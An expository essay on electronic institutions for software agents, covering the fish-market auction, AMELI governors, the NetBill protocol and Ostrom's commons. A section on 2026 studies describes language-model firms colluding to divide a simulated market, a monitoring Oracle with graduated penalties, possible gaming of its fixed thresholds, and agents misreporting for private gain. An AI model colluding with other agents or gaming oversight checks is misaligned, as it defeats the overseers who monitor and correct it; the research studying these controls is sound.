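*Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, uses the fish market as a worked example for its formal model of such institutions. The market has seven roles. Buyers and sellers come from outside, and the staff consists of an auctioneer, a seller-administrator, a buyer-administrator, an accountant and a supervisor. An agent cannot be a buyer or seller while it is the auctioneer. The institution also fixes a vocabulary, so that every agent means the same thing by a box number, a price, a bid, a sale or a withdrawal. Each message combines these terms with a marker for what the sender is doing, which in the auction is *inform* for the auctioneer and *commit* for the buyers.

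Agents exchange messages in scenes, which are structured conversations. For each scene, the designer lists the possible states, the messages that can move the scene from one state to another, the role an agent needs to send each message, and any further conditions. The auction scene admits one auctioneer and up to 100 buyers. Its five states are the start, bidding, calling a price, declaring a winner and the end. The specification doesn't name individual agents, so the market can run the same scene every day with different participants.

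Transitions connect the scenes. At an "or" transition, an agent chooses where to go next, while at an "and" transition agents wait for one another. When the supervisor decides to close the market, for example, the auctioneer, the accountant and the two administrators can leave only together. An agent gives up its role when it leaves a scene and has the neutral role of guest until it enters another, so a buyer waiting between scenes cannot bid.

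Many of the institution's norms are implicit in this structure. A buyer cannot bid on a box before the auctioneer offers it, for instance, because the scene has no such move. Other norms create obligations that extend from one scene to another. Noriega calls them "rules of behaviour", and one about payment might look like this:

`uttered(auction, sale(Box, Price, Buyer)) → uttered(settlement, payment(Box, Price, Buyer))`

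The left-hand side is true if the auctioneer has sent the sale message in the auction scene. The buyer must then send the message on the right-hand side in the settlement scene.

### One buyer, from admission to settlement

Suppose an agent arrives at the market with 500 euros to spend. The auctioneer has a box of hake with a starting price of 120 euros, a reserve price of 80 and a price step of 5. D'Inverno and colleagues specify the auction scene message by message, but for registration and settlement they give only the scene and the staff role, so the wording of those messages here is illustrative.

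| Stage | Message | Role needed to send it | Institutional fact it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | approval of the agent's request to join | institution manager, a program that belongs to the system | the agent is a participant |
| Registration | acceptance of the agent as a buyer | buyer-administrator | the agent may enter the auction, with 500 euros of credit |
| Opening | offer of the box at 120 euros | auctioneer | bidding is open and the price is 120 |
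| Price calls | further offers at 115, 110, 105 and 100 | auctioneer | each new figure becomes the price |
| Bid | commitment to buy the box at 100 | buyer | the agent has made a bid, and no other buyer can bid on the box |
| Sale | announcement that the box is sold at 100 | auctioneer | the agent has bought the box, and its credit falls to 400 |
| Settlement | invoice for the box | accountant | the account is settled and the agent may leave |

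The auctioneer lowers the price after 200 milliseconds without a bid. If the next price would not be above the reserve, the auctioneer withdraws the box instead. When a bid arrives, the system compares the price with the buyer's credit. A buyer with only 90 euros could signal a bid at 100 by sending the same commitment as a buyer with enough credit, but the bid would not be valid. The scene would stay in its bidding state, and someone else could still take the box.

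The auctioneer's announcement, not the bid, completes the purchase. It also adds a percentage of the price to the auctioneer's earnings. The buyer then reaches an "or" transition, which leads either to the settlement scene or out of the market. Only buyers with no purchases to settle can leave the market, so this buyer has to see the accountant first.

### ISLANDER, AMELI and the governors

Designers draw the scenes and the connections between them in a graphical tool called ISLANDER. The tool checks the design for certain faults, such as structural errors that could leave agents stuck, then produces a file in XML, a standard text format. Outside developers can use this file to build agents that follow the rules, and a companion tool generates the skeleton of an agent from it.

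AMELI runs the finished design. It starts one program to manage the institution and others to manage the scenes and transitions. It also gives every participating agent an intermediary called a governor, which holds a local version of the institution's rules. Agents cannot message one another directly, so everything they send goes through their governors.

Suppose the buyer's program tries to cheat by announcing that the box is sold for one euro. The governor checks the message against the agent's role and the current state of the scene. Only an auctioneer can announce a sale, so the governor does not pass the message on. The scene manager leaves the scene unchanged, and no other agent receives the announcement. The governor also blocks a genuine bid if it arrives before the auctioneer has offered the box.

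The label for the sender's role thus has the same function as the formula for institutional power in an Event Calculus specification. However, the system does not represent permission separately from power. If the scene accepts a message from an agent, the agent had both the power and the permission to send it. An agent in AMELI cannot act like Makinson's priest, who marries a couple validly but against the rules, because the governor would block any message that was not permitted.

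### Regimentation and enforcement

AMELI relies on regimentation, which makes a forbidden act ineffective, rather than enforcement, which punishes the act afterwards. The traditional market that d'Inverno and colleagues describe uses both. A bid beyond the buyer's credit is invalid, and the buyer cannot return until the accounting office restores the credit.

Noriega recommends strict regimentation for electronic commerce, where traders need to know that every transaction will follow the agreed procedure and designers can decide beforehand who bears which risks. Under regimentation, nobody has to detect violations or work out a suitable penalty. In *Modeling Agent Institutions*, which compares several such systems, Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues also think that electronic markets may need full regimentation, but a system for resolving conflicts may not.

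The main difficulty is that the designer has to foresee every legitimate move. Noriega gives the example of medical protocols, which must leave physicians free to deal with atypical cases and unexpected developments. A governor that blocked an unlisted treatment could harm the patient. Government procurement also involves some discretion. If officials will sometimes break the procedure, the system needs a way to record the breach, penalise it or call in a human authority.

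A regimented system also enforces any mistakes in its specification. The list of auction messages that d'Inverno and colleagues publish appears to contain one. It requires the price in a sale announcement to be no higher than the reserve, a condition that belongs to withdrawals. The auctioneer calls only prices above the reserve, so a system that followed the list as printed would never allow a fish to be sold. A human auctioneer would ignore the error. d'Inverno and colleagues acknowledge that ISLANDER checks only some of the properties a correct design should have.

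Finally, governors control only what passes through them, so they can't stop a fisherman from selling directly to a buyer on the quay. Noriega says that the market depends on sellers not doing this and on ownership of the fish really changing hands, and that contracts and other legal devices usually secure these conditions. Even a fully regimented auction therefore depends on ordinary enforcement outside it.

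ANTE, a system that Fornara and colleagues describe, lets agents negotiate contracts while it runs and then monitors whether they keep them. ANTE's designers made the sanctions adjustable because self-interested agents may exploit gaps in a contract. Higher sanctions discourage violations but also make contracts riskier to sign, so agents may make fewer of them. Another successor, OCeAN, requires designers to specify institutional powers separately from obligations, prohibitions and permissions. This lets them represent a valid act that breaks a rule, which they cannot do with AMELI's role labels alone.

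Grossi, Dignum and Meyer (2007), in *A Formal Road from Institutional Norms to Organizational Structures*, criticise ISLANDER for a different reason. It can express rules about particular messages but cannot connect them to the more abstract norms they are meant to implement. Their example is a web service that must not discriminate by citizenship. The service sends message 33 to accept a request and message 38 to reject one. If it sends 33 to Dutch users and 38 to everyone else, it breaks the norm, although both messages are legitimate in themselves. Grossi and colleagues add rules that define message 33 as acceptance, message 38 as rejection, and the whole procedure as discrimination, so the designer can prove that the procedure violates the norm. ISLANDER could include a rule against the procedure but would not record which norm the rule came from.

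### Informal interaction and shadow institutions

A governor can stop anything an agent tries to do, which raises doubts about the agent's autonomy. d'Inverno and colleagues point out that agents still decide whether to join, which roles to play, what to say and when to leave, and that the institution never interferes with their internal reasoning. This is a good defence for a bidding program, whose owner knows the rules and wants them to bind everyone else. But the agent can't break a rule for a good reason and accept the consequences, a choice that people often value.

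Murray-Rust, Papapanagiotou and Robertson (2015), in *Softening electronic institutions to support natural interaction*, argue that electronic institutions demand too much of participants for most human activity online. Before people can take part in one, they have to discover it, commit to its procedure, learn its language and fit what they want to say to its current state. Friends planning an evening out are unlikely to do this, and they would also have to leave the social network where they already talk.

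Their alternative is the "shadow institution", a program that follows a conversation on an existing network without controlling it. The program specifies which acts would make sense next at each point, so a few simple rules are enough to recognise them and it can ignore everything else. In one example, people waiting for taxis at an airport post their destinations on Twitter with a tag for the place of departure. If two are going to nearby places, the program notifies both. In another, the program follows a discussion about a group event, keeps track of who is coming and what they prefer, and summarises this on request.

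These programs rely on constitutive rules, under which a post with the right tag counts as an offer to share a taxi. They have hardly any need for prohibitions, because they can't stop anyone from posting. A governor rejects a malformed bid, but a shadow institution may treat a joke as an offer, so Murray-Rust and colleagues advise designers to choose activities where such ambiguity is unlikely. They built working versions of these examples but reported no field trials. The approach suits activities in which mistakes do little harm. It would hardly suit a fish auction, where a message that merely resembled a bid could lead to a sale.

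### Governance graphs for language-model agents

In 2026 several researchers returned to these ideas to manage agents based on large language models. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that training and written instructions cannot guarantee good behaviour from groups of such agents. A model may acquire goals that its developers did not intend and disregard instructions that conflict with them. Agents that behave well individually may also start to collude when they interact. The paper proposes a "governance graph", which specifies who can act, what others can observe, which acts carry penalties, and how the system records and reviews evidence.

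*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same main title, tests the proposal in a simulated market and cites the Barcelona institutions as a precedent. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly choose how much to make of two products. The price of each product falls as total output rises, an arrangement known as a Cournot market. The firms see past prices, quantities and profits and can keep notes, but they can't message each other. In 2024, Lin and colleagues had found that firms in such a market often divide it between them, with each concentrating on one product.

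Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measure this division in two ways. The first is the concentration of sales of each product, calculated by adding the squares of the firms' market shares. With two firms, the result is 0.5 if they share sales equally and 1 if one firm makes all the sales. The second is how unevenly each firm divides its output between the products. Firms with different costs may specialise to some extent without colluding, so the researchers compare both figures with their values at the market's equilibrium, where neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output. Each run then receives a score from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). A run scores 4 if, for example, concentration is more than 80% above its equilibrium level.

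The experiment compares three regimes. Firms in the ungoverned regime are told only to maximise long-run profit. Firms in the "constitutional" regime also receive a written notice that prohibits collusion, market division and artificial limits on output, and warns that their decisions may be monitored, but nothing happens to a firm that ignores the notice. In the third regime, a public governance graph attaches penalties to signs of collusion.

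Before the first round of this third regime, the system issues a "manifest", a machine-readable file that contains the graph and the rules for applying it. A detection program called the Oracle then looks for four signs of coordination:

- firms changing their output sharply in the same direction at the same time;
- firms' outputs staying unusually similar for several rounds;
- high concentration in the sales of a product;
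- heavy specialisation by a firm.

When the evidence passes fixed thresholds, the Oracle opens a case. A policy program requests a change in the firm's status, and another program, the Controller, checks that the manifest allows the change and carries it out. A firm can go from active to warned, then fined, then suspended, and it can return to active status through good conduct or, for some penalties, after a set time. A fine is 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and at least $200. A suspended firm produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

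The penalties are meant to satisfy a simple condition:

`p × S ≥ Δπ`

Here p is the probability that collusion leads to a sanction, S is the expected loss if it does, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If colluding earned a firm an extra 300 dollars and had a one-in-two chance of leading to a sanction, S would have to be at least 600 dollars for a firm that cared only about profit to have no reason to collude.

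Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used three lightweight models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three of the six pairings matched a model with itself, and three matched different models. Each regime had 90 runs:

| Result | Ungoverned | Written constitution | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scoring 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
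| Runs scoring 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The governance graph reduced the mean score in all six pairings. The constitution had mixed effects. It lowered the mean from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but the mean rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini. The threat of punishment rarely prevented violations altogether. The system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs included at least one of these.

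The results are good evidence that penalties with feedback changed the firms' behaviour more than a static prohibition did, but they don't show how much of the effect came from the penalties. Every round, firms under the governance graph also received a notice of their status with advice to spread production across both products, while the constitution stayed the same. The Oracle also penalises concentration and specialisation, the two things that determine the collusion score, so a firm could improve its score by avoiding them without competing harder on price. Some of the fall in profits came from the fines themselves. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game the fixed thresholds, and that a market with only two firms leaves out much of real commerce.

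### Who can sanction a firm

No firm in the experiment has the power to sanction another. The Oracle can open a case but cannot fine anyone, and the Controller can impose only the sanctions that the manifest provides for a firm's current status. For example, it cannot move a firm directly from active to suspended. The system rejected 244 suspension requests because the evidence of coordination had not lasted long enough.

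A firm can choose to collude, but it can't refuse the penalty, because the Controller deducts a fine from the firm's payoff and sets a suspended firm's output to zero. The rule against collusion therefore relies on enforcement, while the penalties are regimented. Human courts usually lack this advantage, since a convicted company can delay payment or hide its money.

The power to sanction belongs to a fixed program, and no agent can gain or lose it during a run. The researchers keep the power to change the rules, because they write the manifest before the firms start trading. A firm therefore can't take over the office that punishes it. However, the graph contains no procedure for the firms to replace a Controller that worked badly, so they would depend on the researchers to replace it.

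### Better rules or better agents

Rules take effort to design and run, and a more capable model might make them unnecessary. Han (2026) compares adding rules with improving the model in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* Han uses "institution" broadly to mean external rules about who can see and report information, which reports count as evidence, how a shared record changes, and how the final decision-maker sees that record.

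In one task, the system has to find the right answer among twelve candidates by combining the clues on sixteen cards. Four workers receive four cards each and copy out their clues. The institution checks every copy against the card, and only accurate copies count as evidence and go on a public table, from which another agent chooses the answer. With these rules, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, always found the answer. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B, with the same number of calls but no such rules, found it 42% of the time. When three workers received only two cards each, however, the small model succeeded just 26% of the time, because essential clues were often missing from the table.

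Han also simulated agents that could misreport what they knew for private gain. Checking 10% of their reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%. When the checks could not reveal whether a report was false, punishment did not improve accuracy at any of the four levels tested. This result supports the emphasis on observable acts in the older literature on software institutions. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the two that Han tested as reporters were honest in all 2,400 of their decisions.

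Stronger models sometimes made the rules redundant. Han gave three models tasks such as identifying which of several dated records was current, and compared useful rules with deliberately broken ones. DeepSeek V3.2 did much better with the useful rules, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well with either because it could work out the same information from the raw records. Han concludes that an institution helps most when stronger reasoning would not fix the problem, the rules depend on something the system can reliably check, and the agent making the decision can use the result.

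This kind of substitution applies to processing information but not to institutional power. A more capable bidder might predict exactly when the auctioneer will announce a sale, but it still couldn't make the announcement. Greater intelligence also gives a firm no reason to stop colluding when collusion is profitable.

Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tried to find out which properties of a system depend on its agents and which on its rules. They built Copperhollow, a simulated mining settlement in which a central ledger accepts or refuses every attempted act after comparing it with the state of the world. Only accepted acts become part of the settlement's history. They predicted that five properties would survive changes to the agents:

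- The settlement has a single accepted history.
- Every invalid act receives a refusal with a stated reason.
- An agent's duties can be recovered from the ledger if the agent loses its memory.
- The ledger never accepts the same piece of work twice.
- The ledger never accepts a false claim to have completed a duty.

Marsden and colleagues then disrupted the agents in several ways. Removing the filter that decides which observations an agent remembers increased the average number of stored beliefs from 817 to about 44,000, and accepted acts fell from 16.7 to 5.7 per run. In other runs, they shut agents down halfway through a task or replaced them all with a language model. They also told agents about a load of ore that didn't exist. Agents that trusted the source tried to act on this information roughly 900 times per run, while agents that distrusted the source never did. The ledger rejected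 all 5,455 attempts.

All five properties survived every disruption, although some were tested harder than others. The language model claimed 2,581 times to have completed a duty and was right every time, so the ledger never had to reject a false claim. The rules protected the settlement's history, but efficiency still depended heavily on the quality of the agents. When another agent had reserved something they needed, the original agents tried to use it about 41 times per run, while the language model gave up after one to three attempts.

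The quality of the rules also mattered. In separate experiments that used the same agents throughout, a tribunal had to explain why parts of the mine had collapsed. In 107 cases of sabotage, it blamed the wrong cause or person 44 times. After the researchers added one rule that made the evidence show whether a warning sign had appeared suddenly, the tribunal made this mistake only four times.

An obvious objection to these experiments is that Marsden and colleagues designed the ledger to reject invalid acts, so the result was to be expected. They reply that engineers also design databases to stay consistent, and still need to test whether they do so under load. The reply is fair, but they tested the ledger only with confused, interrupted or misinformed agents. None of these agents had an incentive to look for a way around the ledger, so the experiments do not show whether its guarantees would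 hold against a capable agent that had one.

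## An online payment protocol in which roles are applied for and lost

AMELI rules out valid moves that break a rule, but Artikis and Sergot allow for them in their specification of NetBill, a protocol for selling digital goods such as songs and books over the internet. In their version, a consumer asks a merchant for a quote, the merchant names a price, and the consumer accepts it. The merchant then sends the goods to an intermediation server, a third party that both sides trust, and the consumer sends the server an electronic payment order. The server transfers the money and sends each side a receipt, with the goods attached to the consumer's copy. It can cancel the transaction if the payment does not clear or the goods are not of the agreed quality.

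The specification is a set of Event Calculus rules that a program can run. The rules have four levels: what agents are able to do, what they have the power to do, what they may or must do, and what happens when they break a rule.

### Quoting, accepting and paying

In the basic version, any merchant has the power to quote any price to any consumer. A valid quote stays open for ten time units, during which the consumer has the power to accept it:

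`pow(Consumer, accept_quote(Consumer, Merchant, Goods, Price)) = true holdsAt Time`
`← consumer ∈ role_of(Consumer) holdsAt Time ∧ merchant ∈ role_of(Merchant) holdsAt Time`
`∧ quote(Merchant, Consumer, Goods, Price) = Expiry holdsAt Time ∧ Expiry ≥ Time`

An agent can be both a merchant and a consumer, so `role_of` gives a set of roles, and ∈ means "is among". The consumer's power depends on both its own role and the merchant's.

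A valid acceptance creates a contract. The consumer must then pay the agreed price by a deadline, and the merchant must deliver the goods as described. A payment order for less than the price does not discharge the consumer's obligation.

Permission to accept a quote requires the power to do so and enough money:

`per(Consumer, accept_quote(Consumer, Merchant, Goods, Price)) = true holdsAt Time`
`← pow(Consumer, accept_quote(Consumer, Merchant, Goods, Price)) = true holdsAt Time`
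`∧ bank_account(Consumer) = (Balance, Available) holdsAt Time ∧ Available ≥ Price`

The available amount includes any overdraft. Artikis and Sergot suggest this condition to deter consumers from making contracts they probably can't honour. Available funds also limit ability, because a consumer can send payment orders only up to the available amount. Suppose a consumer has an open quote for 40 but only 10 available. It has the ability and the power to accept the quote, but it doesn't have permission and will be unable to pay.

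The power to accept depends only on roles and open quotes, so other participants do not need to see the consumer's bank balance. A merchant can know that it has a contract without knowing whether the consumer broke a rule by accepting.

A merchant has permission to send a quote if the consumer has asked for one, or if the merchant has sent that consumer fewer than ten unsolicited quotes. In the basic version, an eleventh unsolicited quote is still valid, and the consumer can turn it into a contract, but the merchant pays a fine. If the fine is larger than the merchant's balance, the program takes the fine plus interest from the overdraft. If the overdraft can't cover it, the program takes nothing, so a merchant with no money could keep advertising for free. Artikis and Sergot deal with this by suspending the merchant's power to quote once it has sent 100 unsolicited quotes to one consumer.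 The merchant recovers this power if the count falls over time.

### A forbidden acceptance and an invalid one

In Artikis and Sergot's sample run of the protocol, agent 1 quotes agent 3 a price of 23 for a book at time 15. Agent 3 accepts at time 22, although it has less than 23 available. The quote is still open and both agents hold the right roles, so the acceptance creates a contract, and agent 1 sends the book to the server.

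The program also records that agent 3 accepted without permission. This would have no consequences if agent 3 paid in full, but it sends a payment order for only 13 at time 28, and the deadline passes at time 32. A consumer that had permission to accept would lose the power to accept quotes for ten time units. Agent 3 loses the consumer role altogether because it had already broken the rule against accepting quotes it can't afford.

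At time 34, agent 3 quotes agent 2 a price of 40 for some music. Agent 2 sends an acceptance at time 48. The message has the right form, but the quote expired at time 44, so agent 2 no longer has the power to accept it. There is no contract, and neither agent owes the other anything. Agent 2 faces no penalty either, since the rule on forbidden acceptances covers only consumers that had the power to accept. It asks for another quote, and agent 3 now quotes 44.

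Pınar Yolum and Munindar Singh had also used NetBill as an example, but specified it in terms of commitments, which are roughly obligations that one agent owes another. Artikis and Sergot object that commitments are not enough, because a protocol must also identify when a consumer has the legal capacity to accept a quote. Agent 2's failed acceptance supports their objection, because the agent lacked the capacity to create an obligation but had not broken one.

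### Applying for a role and leaving it

A separate role-management protocol determines who the merchants and consumers are. An agent has the power to apply to be a consumer if it has a bank balance of at least 1,000, is not already a consumer, has no application pending and is not under a ban. It sends the application to a role-assigning authority, which has the power to grant it under this rule:

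`pow(Authority, assign(Authority, Applicant, consumer)) = true holdsAt Time`
`← authority ∈ role_of(Authority) holdsAt Time ∧ applied(consumer, Applicant) = true holdsAt Time`
`∧ merchants = M holdsAt Time ∧ consumers = C holdsAt Time ∧ M ≥ (C + 1)/2`

The last condition prevents the authority from admitting a consumer if that would result in more than twice as many consumers as merchants. With two merchants and two consumers, for example, the authority can admit a third consumer because 2 is greater than half of 3.

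In the sample run, agents 4 and 5 apply at times 20 and 21. The authority admits only agent 4, although there is room for both. It has the power to admit agent 5 but no duty to do so. Artikis and Sergot leave open how the decision is made. An elected agent could choose, a committee could vote or debate, or the system could hold a lottery.

The authority later loses its power to admit agent 5. After agent 3 loses the consumer role and agent 1 leaves, only one merchant and two consumers remain, so a third consumer would exceed the limit of two consumers per merchant. The power returns when agent 4 also becomes a merchant at time 47. The limit applies only to admissions, so a merchant can still leave even if its departure pushes the ratio above two to one.

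The published rules include no act that appoints or removes an authority. If an authority kept turning away qualified applicants, the participants would have no procedure for replacing it.

A merchant has the power to resign only if it has no open quotes and no goods left to deliver. It sends its resignation to the authority but does not need the authority's consent. At time 25, agent 3 tries to resign as a consumer and fails because it still owes money for the book. At time 44, it tries to resign as a merchant and fails because it has two open quotes, one of them about to expire. Agent 1 resigns successfully at time 33, when it has no open quotes or outstanding obligations.

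Agents can also lose roles against their will. Disqualification removes all of an agent's roles, but the agent may apply again unless it is also banned. A role can have a fixed term, or last only as long as its holder meets the entry conditions. Agent 3 would have failed such a test when it accepted the quote for the book, because new consumers need a balance of 1,000 and it had less than 23 available. Artikis and Sergot give an optional rule that suspends agents that fail it. If the designer had also made the power to accept quotes depend on that rule, agent 3's acceptance would have been invalid, and agent 1 would not have had a contract with a buyer that couldn't pay.

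### Losing a role in the middle of a trade

The sample run ends with a trade unfinished. Agent 3's new quote of 44, which it sends at time 52, is open until time 62. At time 55, agent 3 misses the deadline for delivering some other music, for which agent 4 has already paid, and the program suspends it from the merchant role. Suppose that the penalty were to lose the merchant role, as agent 3 earlier lost the consumer role. The published rules would then have these effects:

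1. From time 53 to time 55, agent 2 has the power to accept the quote.
2. At time 55, agent 3 loses the merchant role. From time 56, the rule's condition on the merchant's role fails, so agent 2 has no power to accept, although the quote has not expired.
3. At time 58, agent 2 sends an acceptance. It creates no contract, so agent 2 owes no money and agent 3 owes no music.
4. If the authority makes agent 3 a merchant again at time 59, agent 2 can accept the quote from time 60 to time 62. None of the published rules deletes a quote when its sender loses the role.

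Agent 2 thus loses a power because of a dispute between two other agents. The resignation rule protects consumers when a merchant wants to escape its own quotes, but not when someone else removes the merchant.

Suspension has a different effect because a suspended merchant still holds its role, and the rule for accepting a quote does not check for suspension. In the published run, agent 2 could therefore accept at time 58 and have a contract with a suspended merchant. Artikis and Sergot write that a suspended merchant cannot establish contracts, but under their rules this applies only to contracts based on new quotes.

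| | Merchant suspended | Merchant loses the role |
|---|---|---|
| New quotes | invalid | invalid |
| Quotes already open | consumers can still accept them | consumers cannot accept them |
| Obligations not yet met | remain | end, according to Artikis and Sergot |
| Return to trading | when the suspension ends | after a new application |

The protocol's treatment of obligations is questionable because an agent that is expelled from its role is released from them. Suppose agent 2 had accepted the quote at time 54, just before agent 3 lost its role. Agent 3 could not have escaped its duty to deliver by resigning, but expulsion would have ended that duty. Similarly, a consumer expelled over one unpaid debt would be free of its other debts. An agent that owes a lot might therefore prefer expulsion to suspension, even though expulsion is the heavier penalty. The intermediation server limits the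 harm because it can cancel a transaction if one side fails to perform, but the other side still loses the deal.

The published rules don't produce this result. Under them, the obligation to pay begins with a valid acceptance and ends with payment or the deadline, whether or not the debtor is still a consumer. If a program ran only these rules, the debt would remain after the consumer had left. That seems the better policy, since the other party has done nothing to lose its claim, but a designer should state it in the rules.

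Such gaps are easy to miss when reading a specification, but running it can reveal them. Mantenoglou, Pitsikalis and Artikis (2022) developed a way to evaluate such rules as events arrive, even when the rules depend on one another in a circle, in *Stream Reasoning with Cycles*. *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* (2026) uses a protocol based on NetBill to test genRTEC, a system in which language models write the specifications. Good test cases for the generated specifications would include agents that lose their roles while they have open quotes and unpaid debts.

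### Officials who must recognise a fact

NetBill's authority has power over other agents' powers, since making an agent a consumer gives that agent the power to accept quotes. But once a consumer sends a valid acceptance, the contract exists without any official having to confirm it. *Delegation of Power in Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella and van der Torre, 2006) argues that many institutional facts depend on an agent in charge of recognising them on the institution's behalf.

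They call this arrangement delegation of power and divide it into two parts. One is a constitutive rule under which the agent's act creates the institutional fact. The other is a goal, which they attribute to the normative system, that the fact be recognized. In NetBill, for example, the server might have to certify that a song file was of the agreed quality. The constitutive rule would make any certificate it issued official, but would not give it the task of checking files. That task would come from the goal that good files receive certificates. If the server had the task without the rule, its findings would have no official effect.

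Artikis and Sergot come close to this when they suggest that the server could have both the power to transfer funds and an obligation to use it in certain circumstances. But to keep the example short, they assume that the server always fulfils this obligation, and their rules reduce a merchant's balance directly when the merchant incurs a fine. The specification therefore can't represent a fine that the server fails to collect. Boella and van der Torre's account can distinguish between a fine being due and being collected, because it treats the official's act as a separate step.

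Under Singh's definition, which Artikis and Pitt describe in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, an agent's power also depends on the cooperation of others. An agent has power over another's commitments if their group is committed to making the changes that the agent requests. If the group breaks that commitment, the request may change nothing. In NetBill, by contrast, a valid acceptance takes effect at once.

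Fornara and Colombetti (2008), in *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, deal with officials who fail to act. In their example, an auctioneer has to lower the price if nobody bids within a set time. If the auctioneer doesn't do so by a deadline, the system that runs the auction gains the power to announce the lower price itself and to reduce the auctioneer's public reputation. The auctioneer must also pay a fine for the violation. The auction can therefore continue without a new auctioneer. NetBill has no comparable rule for cases where the authority that assigns roles ignores applications.

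### Powers to change the rules

Artikis and Sergot call their specification static, because the participants can't change it during a run. Even if all the merchants and consumers thought the required balance of 1,000 was too high, they would have no valid way to lower it. Artikis and Sergot planned to add a "meta-protocol" through which participants could argue about, negotiate or vote on a proposed change.

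In the 2010 model by Nir Oren, Michael Luck and Simon Miles, an agent can have the power to create, modify or delete a norm, and an agent can also have the power to change such powers. In a marketplace, for example, one agent might have the power to abolish the limit on unsolicited quotes, while another has the power to take that power away. The NetBill authority, by contrast, can only bring an agent under rules that already exist.

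Jones and colleagues objected that this model explains the exercise of a power only in English. This objection is more serious when the power is over norms. If an agent announces that the advertising limit no longer applies, merchants need to know whether the announcement was valid before they send more quotes. If the rule for deleting a norm is unclear, every later quote could be in doubt, whereas an unclear rule for accepting a quote puts only one contract in doubt.

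### Roles that follow from conduct

*Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems* (Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2013) removes the need to apply for a role. The system assigns each agent a role based on its first action on joining, such as choosing to buy or to sell, and can change the role when the agent does something else. Norms are stored as conditional rules. Whenever an agent acts, an event occurs or a deadline passes, a program checks which rules now apply and notifies the affected agents of their new rights and responsibilities.

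This method would have given agent 5 a place in the market as soon as it met the conditions, and no authority could have kept it out without a reason. The drawback is that nobody can reject an applicant that meets the written conditions but looks untrustworthy.

Derakhshan and colleagues also show that designers can choose which requirements to build into a role and which to write into a rule as conditions. Suppose an auction rule requires payment from an agent that is a member, has made a bid, has had it accepted, has made the highest bid, and has seen the auction close. One designer could define only the role of member and write the other four conditions into the rule. Another could define a role of "successful bidder" that includes all five, and require every successful bidder to pay. Many narrow roles take more work before the system starts. With a few broad roles, agents have more norms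 to consider while the system runs, possibly conflicting ones, so they may take longer to decide what to do.

Their norms can also specify who benefits. A bidder, for instance, might have the right to an acknowledgement from the auctioneer within a certain time. Sanctions can include rewards and compensation as well as punishments. In NetBill, the formula for an obligation names the agent that must act and the act, but not the agent that has a right to it. For example, the consumer must send a payment order to the server, and a program has to consult the contract to find out which merchant is entitled to the money.

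Derakhshan and colleagues do not treat institutional power as a separate kind of norm, and their set of norms stays fixed during a run. They distinguish external agents, which outsiders design and which may break the rules, from internal agents, which belong to the system, always obey the rules and carry out the sanctions. The method therefore suits a marketplace whose owner supplies all the officials, but it cannot deal with an official that misuses its position.

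## A shared resource run by a head, a gatekeeper and a monitor

The owner of a marketplace can supply officials that always obey the rules, but farmers who share an irrigation canal usually have no such owner and must choose officials from among themselves. Each of those officials has a reason to take extra water. In 2012, Pitt and colleagues specified an institution of this kind for software agents. Its officials decide who can use a shared resource, how much each member gets, and what happens to a member that takes too much.

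Economists call such a resource a common-pool resource. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, defines it as a natural or man-made system large enough to make it costly, though not impossible, to keep people from benefiting from it. Whatever one user takes is unavailable to the others, unlike a weather forecast, which any number of people can use. Her examples include fishing grounds, irrigation canals, parking garages and mainframe computers. A renewable resource lasts as long as users don't, on average, withdraw from it faster than it refills.

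In the "tragedy of the commons", self-interested users exhaust a shared resource that they all need in the long run, because each keeps everything it takes while the damage from overuse is spread among them all. The usual remedies were private ownership and central control, but Ostrom found communities in Spain, Switzerland and Japan that had managed without either, some for centuries. Pitt and colleagues wanted to share resources this way in wireless networks, cloud computing and electricity grids, where agents share power or processing time and decisions must be made too quickly for a human operator. They care more about whether the arrangement lasts than whether any single round of sharing is optimal.

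### Ostrom's principles and levels of rules

One of Ostrom's cases is the irrigated land around Valencia, where farmers on two canals wrote down their rules in 1435. The farmers on each canal meet every two or three years to elect a chief executive, the syndic, who must own and farm land that the canal serves. The syndic can levy fines and appoints a small staff of ditch-riders to patrol the canal. Farmers waiting their turn for water can watch the farmer ahead and the ditch-riders, and a syndic who allocates water unfairly can lose the job.

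Ostrom drew eight design principles from long-lived institutions like this one. Pitt and colleagues turned the first six into Event Calculus rules:

| Ostrom's principle | What Pitt and colleagues specify |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | applying for membership, admission and expulsion |
| 2. Rules for taking and providing resources that suit local conditions | several methods of allocation, which the institution can switch between |
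| 3. A say in changing the rules for those they affect | votes on the method of allocation |
| 4. Monitors who are users or answer to them | a monitor, whom the head appoints from among the members |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | a count of each member's offences and a sanction level |
| 6. Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | appeals against sanctions |
| 7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | nothing, because the model contains no outside authority |
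| 8. Several layers of organisation in larger systems | nothing, left for later work |

Ostrom also distinguishes three levels of rules. Operational rules govern daily matters, such as when and for how long a farmer can open a gate, and who checks. Collective-choice rules determine how the users or their officials make the operational rules, and constitutional-choice rules determine who can make the collective-choice rules and how. Giving an irrigation association a council of nine members instead of five, for example, is a decision at a deeper level than the operational rules.

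People make each type of decision in an arena, such as a legislature, a court or the local coffeehouse. The rules at the next level down stay fixed while they decide. Those rules are usually harder and more expensive to change, so people know roughly what to expect from one another.

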